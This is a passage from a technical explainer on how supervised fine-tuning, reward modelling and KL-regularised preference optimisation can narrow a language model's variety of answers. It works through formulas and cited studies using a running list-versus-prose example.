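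In the second language, the researchers first trained the models to favour a few dozen common tokens, much as a pretrained chatbot may already favour lists. The average collision ratio was about 5.2 before fine-tuning and still about 4.5 after 500 training sequences. Most of the excess at that point came from differences between training runs. The original preference did not explain it, because the alignment term was negative. At intermediate sample sizes the alignment term did add to the repetition, but it never accounted for more than 31% of the excess.

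Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far variety can be off. If C is the probability that two independent answers match, then

|C(model) − C(data)| ≤ √KL(data‖model)

The proof treats each pair of answers as a single draw. The KL divergence between the distributions of pairs is twice the divergence between the distributions of single answers, and Pinsker's inequality uses this to limit how much the match probabilities can differ. For a model that writes lists 95% of the time, the forward KL is 0.14, so the gap can be at most 0.37, and the actual gap is 0.23.

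Cross-entropy training reduces this KL divergence, so a model that comes close enough to the best possible loss must also have about the right variety. The guarantee is weak for whole answers because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average error of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens, where the formula allows any gap. The guarantee is more useful for a single choice, such as the format of an answer.

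### Surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a question and listed the possible answers. The setup resembles the company's situation because many people answered the same question and the data show how their answers split.

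Three of the models started out too repetitive, with median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. With all the data, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02, or between 1.03 and 1.08 when the models were compared with people whose answers weren't used to train them or check their progress.

The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a ratio close to 1 before fine-tuning, but small amounts of data pushed it as high as 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it came back down. That starting ratio was misleading, because a model can have the right amount of variety and still favour the wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the typical gap between a model's answers and people's was at least 32 percentage points of probability for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced it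 to between 6 and 11 points.

In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on accepted human solutions to programming problems from the CodeNet collection. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so they compared the programs' structure. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and the two Gemma models were less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1. The comparison ignored comments, layout and variable names, so it gives little evidence about style in the everyday sense.

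These experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers, and that more data can correct errors in both directions, but the conditions were favourable. Each survey answer is one choice from a short list, and the data contain many people's answers to each question. An instruction dataset usually pairs each prompt with one answer, so the model has to learn from other prompts that another format would have been acceptable.

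*Learning to vary* (2025) gives some evidence that recording several answers matters. It fine-tuned language models on several people's guesses at the next word of a passage, and the models' probabilities moved closer to the spread of human guesses. Training a model only on the most popular guess improved it mainly on passages where people largely agreed.

### Narrower than the base model, or narrower than the data

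Other researchers have concluded that fine-tuning narrows a model's answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with example answers, and measured how much wording answers to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. For OLMo 2, the overlap rose from 12 to 25 on short stories and from 14 to 45 on other short writing tasks. Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, while answer quality improved.

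Klypa and Cherednichenko compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas Skobelev and colleagues compared models with the data they were learning to imitate. Both results can be true. Suppose the company's model wrote lists half the time before fine-tuning and 80% of the time afterwards. The probability that two answers share a format would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, so the model would be less varied even though it matches the file's share of lists exactly. The Alpaca results show that the models became less varied, but not that they exaggerated whatever was common in Alpaca.

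Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety partly to forgetting what the model learned in pretraining and partly to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. To test the second explanation, they used focal loss, which gives extra weight to tokens the model assigns low probability, and the answers became more varied. But focal loss also changes which split minimizes the training loss. With a common exponent of 2, the minimum for the 80/20 file is at about 63% lists instead of 80%. Focal loss would therefore increase variety even if the model had not neglected rare patterns.

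### Learning the majority first

Training may also end before the model has learned the less common behaviour, if the majority's behaviour is faster to learn. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that fine-tuning usually makes too few updates to reach the lowest possible loss.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this for gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks. They split the loss into majority and minority parts. If the minority part is small enough, each solution that fits all the data lies very close to one that fits only the majority, which they call a stereotypical predictor. For most settings of the model, a step that improves the overall fit also improves the fit to the majority. Training can therefore arrive near the stereotypical predictor first, then take a long time to cover the short remaining distance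 to a solution that fits all the data, because the slope there is very gentle.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by removing pictures from one class. With 1% of that class left, an image classifier called ResNet-18 got almost none of the remaining pictures right for about 60 passes through the data. The rare class took 292% longer than the dataset as a whole to reach 90% accuracy with 1% of the class left, 164% longer with 10% and 113% longer with 30%. With 80% left there was no delay.

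The delay varied widely in other datasets. Bluish pictures, which made up about 3% of a set of satellite images, took 45% longer to learn, while records of high-income women, which made up 3% of a set of census data, took 416% longer. Larger image classifiers generally had shorter delays but still needed extra training.

These minorities are separate situations with their own correct answers, like the scarce block positions in the robot-arm tests. Choosing between a list and prose for the same question is different. The average change derived above is proportional to 0.8 − q, so a model that starts at 50% and learns in small steps approaches 80% from below, without first rising to 100%.

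A delay becomes more likely if the format depends on the question. Suppose the company's twenty prose answers had all been replies to people in distress, and the lists had been replies to everyone else. The model would then have to learn when to use prose. Bachoc and colleagues' results suggest that it might begin by writing lists for everyone, and a short training run could end before it learned the difference. Their experiments used images and tables, mostly with minorities much smaller than 20%, and researchers have yet to show the same effect for writing styles in language models.

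### Answers from one or two teachers

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues suggests that the choice of teachers, the models that write example answers for other models, has a large effect. Of the two versions compared earlier, the one called Think lost 62% of its variety of meaning during instruction tuning, and the one called Instruct lost 38%. Think's teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Think lost more than Instruct on each of the 15 tasks, and its largest losses were 78% on a set of conversations about contested values and 79% on questions that invite common misconceptions.

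Instruct's smaller loss of variety reflects a partial recovery, since it started from the instruction-tuned Think model. Its data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the long reasoning that precedes Think's answers. To test whether that reasoning itself caused the loss, the researchers made Think answer without it. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks but variety did not return, which indicates that it was lost during training.

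Think's stories used a wider range of phrases than the pretrained model's, but varied less in meaning. Think scored 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences, compared with 0.23 for the pretrained model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Neither measure counts how often the model chose lists.

By the end of training, the two versions kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct. Instruct had more variety than Think before preference training but lost much more during it. In this case, more varied teachers delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

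The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without the example answers or the preference comparisons. They kept 93% of the variety on average, but they were less capable, and part of that variety was in their mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

The lost variety consisted of mistakes and alternative correct answers, in proportions that depended on the task. On the three mathematics tests, between 57% and 64% of the loss was among correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was less than 10%, so nearly all of the loss came from making fewer mistakes.

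Karouzos and colleagues explain Think's early loss of variety as faithful imitation of its teachers. The two teachers had related training and write similar answers, so a model that predicts those answers well will reproduce their narrow range. If that is right, the exaggeration happened when someone chose the teachers, before instruction tuning began. The comparison with the pretrained model cannot test this explanation, but comparing the variety of Think's answers with that of its teachers' answers would.

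*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of a model, called students, on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. Each student reasoned for about as long as its teacher and wrote answers of similar length. These habits carried over more reliably than skill. The student trained on answers from Kimi-K3, the highest-scoring teacher on the paper's test, scored lowest of the students.

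*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) varied the number of teachers from one to five while keeping the number of example solutions the same. After identical reinforcement learning, every student with several teachers solved more unfamiliar mathematics problems than the student with one. This suggests that mixing teachers helps, although the researchers trained only one model in each condition. They measured problem-solving, so the result doesn't show whether the students preserved each teacher's style.

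### What sampling adds

Even a model that has learned the 80/20 split exactly can produce far more than 80% lists, depending on how its operator draws the answers. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a single choice between two formats, the share of lists becomes

q^(1/T) / [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)]

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04. Lists then make up 0.64/0.68 of the answers, or about 94%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, corresponds to a temperature of zero.

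| Share of lists the model has learned | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

Barzdukas and colleagues saw this effect in their tests. Their model had learned to speak as two characters about equally often, and only one of them would answer a given type of question. It should therefore have been right about half as often as a model that always used the helpful character. At a temperature of 1, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the other model. At a temperature of zero, the figures were 40% and 63%. The researchers attribute this smaller gap to greedy decoding magnifying small imbalances between the characters.

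The table assumes that one token determines the format. But low temperatures favour the most common token, which may not belong to the most common style if that style can begin in several ways. Suppose 80% of the training answers are lists, which start with one of five equally common openings (16% each), and the other 20% are prose, which always starts with the same word. Greedy decoding then produces prose every time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of lists to 76%.

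Sampling settings also affect measurements of variety. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p filter of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the filter is applied after the temperature, as it usually is, a model that had learned to choose lists over prose 86% of the time at a single token would never write prose under these settings. They used the same settings for every model, which makes the comparison fair, but a small difference in what two models have learned can make one of them appear to have lost all variety.

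Raising the temperature can undo some of the narrowing. At T = 2, a model that has learned a 95/5 split in favor of lists writes them 81% of the time. But the higher temperature normally applies to every later token too, including those where only a few continuations make sense. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 language models and found that a few valid tokens typically hold most of the probability, while the remaining valid ones are scattered among many invalid ones. A higher temperature makes both the rarer valid tokens and the invalid ones more likely. Filters such as top-p don't solve this, because a filter loose enough to keep the rarer valid tokens also lets in invalid ones, and the errors accumulate as the answer gets longer.

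## How human ratings and reward models come to favour the common style

Suppose the company's fine-tuned chatbot writes lists 80% of the time, and the company pays raters to compare its answers in pairs. If the raters like both formats equally, lists gain nothing from being common, because a list still wins only half of its comparisons with prose. A reward model will favour lists only if raters choose them over prose more than half the time, or if training adds a preference the raters didn't have.

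### From votes to a score

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns a gap of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Boltzmann formula from the obstacle example, with two options and β set to 1.

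Training fits the rewards with the behaviour-cloning loss, using raters' choices in place of drivers' turns. If a share s of raters prefer the list, the loss is lowest when P = s, which makes the reward gap ln[s/(1 − s)]. The gap is zero if raters split evenly, about 0.41 if 60% prefer lists, and about 1.39 if 80% do. If every rater prefers lists, no finite gap minimises the loss, so trainers usually add a small penalty on large rewards.

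The number of lists in the file doesn't enter the formula, but it does affect the amount of evidence. Only about 32 of every 100 of the chatbot's pairs contain one list and one prose answer. If indifferent raters vote on 100 pairs, the share for lists among those 32 typically misses 50% by about nine percentage points, which is enough to produce a gap of about 0.35, though chance is as likely to favour prose as lists.

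Developers often collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the winner, which can exaggerate a real preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that many prominent projects do this and treat disagreement among raters as noise. Suppose five raters vote on each pair, and each vote has an 80% chance of favouring the response formatted as a list. The list then wins the majority 94% of the time, and the fitted reward gap between the two responses roughly doubles, from 1.39 to 2.79. The exaggeration comes from the majority labels, which the reward model has fitted correctly.

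### What one score leaves out

As with the drivers at the obstacle, a gap of ln 4 could mean either that every rater picks the list four times out of five or that 80 raters always pick lists and 20 always pick prose. In the second case, a chatbot that writes only lists gives 20 people a format they would always reject.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual votes in two datasets that had previously included only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

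The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to identify their causes, sometimes finding several for one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and format in 20% and 32%. In one pair, both answers compared the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu, one as a numbered list of differences and the other under a heading for each city. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases. The samples were small, but they suggest that most dissent should not be treated as carelessness.

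The same study trained reward models on both datasets. The models separated the two answers about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a model trained on majority labels still gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.66. Training on all the votes reduced that to 0.58.

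Groups of raters can also disagree consistently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare passages by professional writers and AI models. When the models worked from prompts alone, the odds of choosing the AI passage for its writing quality were 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the others. A single score fitted to all the votes would depend on how many came from each group.

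### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that if comparisons cover all pairs of answers evenly, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

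The Borda count can favour an answer that benefits readers less on average. Suppose 80 readers benefit slightly more from a list, while 20 others use software that reads answers aloud and find lists very hard to follow. The table shows each reader's benefit on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Benefit to each of the 80 | Benefit to each of the 20 | Average benefit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
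| List | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Prose | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 20% |

Prose does more good on average, but the reward model scores lists 1.39 points higher because a vote records only which answer won, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a college-advice chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out this information, which a minority badly needs.

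Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such votes, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if individual tastes scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. Average benefit isn't always the better goal, since it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

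With three or more kinds of answer, the number of copies of each kind matters. Suppose the company adds tables. Eighty percent of raters rank lists first, prose second and tables last, while the other 20% rank prose first, tables second and lists last. The next table shows the average win rates when the raters compare one answer of each kind, and when they compare one list, one prose answer and four nearly identical tables.

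| Answer | Win rate with one table | Win rate with four tables |
|---|---|---|
| List | 80% | 80% |
| Prose | 60% | 84% |
| Each table | 10% | 34% |

Prose moves into first place, although 80% of raters still prefer the list to it, because every rater prefers prose to a table and the extra tables therefore raise its score. Extra copies help whichever answer beats them most reliably, and the common format itself does not rank first here. With only lists and prose, copies cannot change the order, which depends only on which format most raters prefer. Copies would also make no difference if one set of Bradley–Terry rewards described every rater, since training would recover those rewards from any mixture of answers.

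Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method for training reward models is sensitive to near-duplicates and demonstrate it with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored romance highest. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest instead. They chose this case to show the problem, and say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

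### Whether raters prefer familiar text

Typicality bias among raters would give common styles a direct advantage. Psychologists have found similar tendencies elsewhere. In the mere-exposure effect, for example, people come to like things they have met often. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting method it proposes, argues that the same tendency affects preference data. It models the reward as

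r(answer) = true quality + α log p(answer)

Here p is the answer's probability under a base model, which has only been pretrained. A positive α means raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness scores. They then tested whether the difference in average log probability per token predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score.

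| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Rise in chance of winning, from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

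These results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴ for both models on the matched pairs). The estimates are good evidence that typical text gets higher ratings, but they cannot be used as the α in the whole-answer formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Suppose a list is four times as probable as an equally good prose answer, and both are 200 tokens long. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give a gap of 0.79, and the list would win 69% of the time. Measured per token, the difference in log probability is only about 0.007, and the list would win 50.1% of the time.

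A second test compared the probabilities five base models gave to answers with the preference labels in four datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a taste for familiar text, because the answers in a pair could differ in quality, and a better answer may also be more probable. Also, GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

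Even the matched pairs don't measure familiarity to a human reader. A base model's probability depends on its training text, while a rater's sense of what is familiar depends on what that person has read. Two answers can also be equally correct without being equally clear. A muddled sentence is harder for a model to predict and for a person to follow, so raters who cared only about clarity could produce a positive α. Length could also explain the result, because it can affect the average probability per token, raters often favour longer answers, and the regression on matched pairs did not hold length constant.

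Readers don't clearly favour predictable text in fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories that models wrote with and without a reasoning step. The stories written with reasoning were harder for Llama 3.1 70B to predict, yet human readers preferred them in 55.2% of 420 votes. The votes came from only seven readers, who individually preferred the reasoning stories between 36.7% and 80% of the time. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that quality rose very slightly with unpredictability. For passages from the *New Yorker*, the correlation was 0.02 for human text and 0.05 for model text. Raters may therefore value predictability in explanations but care little about it in stories.

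AI judges could also introduce a preference for typical text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, testing each version both as a writer of short stories and as a judge of stories by the other family. Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other.

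When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point, with length held constant. Nik Khah and Bahreini used only ten writing prompts, so they could not rule out growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. These small models' writing therefore became more typical without a matching change in how they judged.

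In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer common words. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The models tended to overvalue more frequent tokens. Reward models are built from pretrained language models, so this preference may come from pretraining as well as from raters. The test also covered only single words, and its result may not extend to style, since a common style can use rare words.

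### Small imbalances in the comparisons

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately trained reward models to prefer a format. They began with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback and removed every example containing the format they were testing. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer used a list and the other was the same answer without the list. They tested the resulting models on 200 pairs that differed only in format.

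| Added list pairs, relative to the original data | How often the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was about 100 pairs. The preference for bold text rose similarly, from 57.5% to 88%, when bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data.

These percentages make the imbalance look smaller than it was. After the filtering, the added pairs were the only ones that compared a list with prose, and the list won all of them. In the Bradley–Terry formula, no finite gap in reward gives a 100% share. The experiment shows that a few consistent comparisons can determine how a reward model treats a format if no other data contradicts them. It doesn't show that a 51/49 split among thousands of mixed pairs would produce a strong preference.

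Existing reward models varied widely on the same kind of test. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the list about 76% of the time, and six open models ranged from 50% to 93.5%. One open model was a revised version of another, with extra training to remove several other biases, and it preferred the list 84% of the time, up from 68.5% for the original.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared an imbalance in ordinary training data with the preferences of people and models. They sampled 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which had been used to train several leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

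The researchers then made controlled pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as a list, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effect of the feature from changes that any rewriting causes. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

The human judges chose structure about as often as the reward models did, so the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% is not clear evidence of amplification. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features tested. Format probably has a weaker effect in ordinary data because the answers there also differ in content.

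Jargon is a better example of a reward model exaggerating a small imbalance. Raters favoured it only slightly in the training data, yet the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the controlled pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred, averaged over all five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. So a reward model can learn to reward a feature that people mildly dislike, although this did not happen with lists.

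### Clearer, or only more common

Lists may be common because readers find them clearer and writers have learned this. If so, the higher scores that reward models give to lists would reflect a real preference among readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. When they retrained reward models to resist each feature, disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, meaning the use of lists.

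*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a much weaker human preference for formatted answers. Two people compared 30 pairs and chose the version with markdown (markup for headings, bold text and lists) 57% of the time. The sample was small, so the margin of error was about 13 points. Four of the five AI judges chose markdown 17 to 40 points more often than the people did, while the fifth, GPT-4o, came close to the human rate. The two studies used different questions, and a list may suit "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" better than many other requests.

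Controlled rewrites rule out that readers prefer lists because more knowledgeable people write them. They don't show whether readers choose lists for clarity or out of habit. To measure clarity, researchers could randomly give readers the list or the prose version of the same advice, then test what they remember or how quickly they find a particular fact. If readers preferred lists but did no better with them, clarity would be a poor explanation for the preference.

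Researchers could also vary which format raters are used to. For a few weeks, one group would read mostly lists and another mostly prose, with the same content, and then both would judge the same new pairs. If their preferences followed the format they had been assigned, that would be evidence that familiarity affects preference. They could vary the questions too. If people like lists because they are clearer, lists should help more with a recipe than with a letter of condolence. None of the preference studies described here tested readers' understanding or controlled which format they were used to.

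A different experiment is needed to find out whether reward models favour a format merely because it is common. Researchers could train one reward model on comparisons in which 80% of the answers are lists, and another on comparisons in which 80% are prose. In both datasets, each format would win half of the pairs that compare a list with prose. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that equally good answers would then get equal scores from either model. If each model still gave higher scores to the format that was more common in its training data, the preference would have come from the reward model's training and not from the raters.

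## How preference optimisation turns a majority into near-certainty

If 80% of raters prefer lists to prose, a well-fitted reward model scores lists 1.39 points higher. RLHF then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. A short calculation gives the share of lists that maximises this objective.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, the objective is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL:

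J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Suppose there are only two possible answers, a list and a prose answer. The policy writes the list with probability q, the reference model writes it with probability q₀, and the list scores Δ points more. The slope of J as q rises is

Δ − β [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

J is highest where the slope is zero, which gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp(Δ/β)

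The best policy takes the reference model's odds and multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. For any number of answers, the same reasoning gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that J equals a constant minus β times the reverse KL from π to π*. Training on this objective therefore amounts to imitating a target distribution, though nobody ever wrote that target down.

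### From 80% of raters to 99.9999% of answers

In the Bradley–Terry model, a share p of raters preferring the list corresponds to a reward gap of ln[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this gap into the formula gives the result of Slocum and colleagues in terms of odds:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer the list, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response and β = 1, the policy's odds are also 4 to 1, so it writes the list 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the policy writes the list 99.9999% of the time.

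The company's chatbot doesn't start out even, because it learned an 80/20 split from its demonstrators. That split multiplies the odds by another 4.

| Raters who prefer the list | Even reference, β = 1 | Even reference, β = 0.1 | 80/20 reference, β = 1 | 80/20 reference, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% | 73% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 81% | 86% |
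| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 94% | 99.99998% |

At β = 0.1, the raters matter far more than the demonstrators. If 60% of raters prefer prose, as in the first row, the list falls from 80% of answers to 6.5%. Prose overtakes the list once its advantage in reward exceeds β ln 4. For that to happen, more than 53.5% of raters must prefer prose at β = 0.1, and more than 80% at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reversal in a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 1.0, and another had a reward of 0.75 but was more probable under the reference model. The formula predicted that the preferred output would change at β ≈ 0.132, and it did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

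When there are more than two answers, one with only a plurality of support can receive nearly all the probability. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four options chosen by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If a single set of rewards fits these preferences and the reference model assigns equal probability to all four options, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the first option 99.996% of the time.

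DPO has the same optimum. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward gap through the policy itself:

r(list) − r(prose) = β [log(π(list)/π(prose)) − log(π_ref(list)/π_ref(prose))]

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward model's scores and fits it directly to the raters' choices. The loss is lowest when the right-hand side equals ln[p/(1 − p)], which gives the same odds as before. If every recorded vote on a pair favours the list, then p = 1 and ln[p/(1 − p)] is infinite, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of the prose answer towards zero for any value of β.

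Preference optimisation also compounds errors from earlier stages. In the earlier example, training a reward model only on the winner of five votes raised the gap from 1.39 to 2.79, which has about the same effect as halving β.

### A taste for typical text as an exponent

Typicality bias makes the reference model's habits count twice. *Verbalized Sampling* adds the term α log π_ref to the true quality of an answer. The optimum then becomes

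π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

If two answers have equal true quality, the last factor cancels, leaving only the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so an 80/20 split between list and prose becomes 0.64 to 0.04, and the list's share rises to 94%. This happens even though the raters' bias is slight, as they choose the list over the equally good prose answer only 53.5% of the time.

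The size of the exponent in real training is uncertain. With the value of 0.57 estimated from HelpSteer, the exponent would be 6.7 at β = 0.1, which would raise the list's share from 80% to 99.99%. But that estimate is per token, so for 200-token answers the equivalent exponent is about 1.03, which raises the share only to 80.6%. The data don't show how raters' taste for typical text changes with an answer's length, so it is unclear which exponent is closer to the truth.

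The formula also assumes that training starts from the same model that defines what is typical. The HelpSteer estimates used base models, while RLHF usually starts from an instruction-tuned model. Suppose the base model writes lists only 30% of the time and the company's tuned chatbot writes them 80% of the time. With α = β, typicality bias would then reduce the share of lists to 63%.

The exponent acts on whole answers, not on styles. If the 80% is divided among many different lists, each may be less probable than a single stock paragraph. A higher exponent then favours the paragraph.

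### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They start from a standard of what the model should do instead. On questions with no single correct answer, they want each answer's probability to match the preferences that the reward model has learned:

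π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

The KL-regularised optimum meets this standard when β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. In general it doesn't, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. This is their main point, because earlier work had often blamed poor or overfitted reward models. Their example is a group of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and a model that favours apples by 90% to 10%. The formula produces almost exactly that model if β = 1 and the reference model already picks apples 80% of the time.

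Their experiments used two older language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. After standard RLHF, the KL divergence between each trained model and the distribution implied by its reward model was 1.16 for OPT and 2.23 for Llama. Their own objective, preference matching, reduced the divergence to 0.68 and 1.57, which still left more than half of it in place. An average divergence doesn't show whether minority answers had disappeared.

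GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reach a similar conclusion by examining the target distribution under common settings. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by only 0.1, the target distribution makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other when β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. A training run that collapses in this way has correctly optimised its objective.

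They also examine the obvious repair, which is to reverse the direction of the penalty. With forward KL, the optimum has a different shape:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For an even reference model and raters who prefer the list 80% of the time, the two penalties give these shares of lists:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
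|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 96.5% |
| 0.01 | 100%, to more than 50 decimal places | 99.6% |

Forward and reverse KL both specify a concentrated target when β is small, as GX-Chen and colleagues say, but reverse KL is more severe. It shrinks the minority's share exponentially, whereas forward KL shrinks it roughly in proportion to β and still leaves about one answer in 29 as prose at β = 0.1.

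### Whether the KL term is to blame

Researchers agree on the formula for the reverse-KL optimum but not on which part of it causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because it does two jobs with one setting. It can be split into two terms:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

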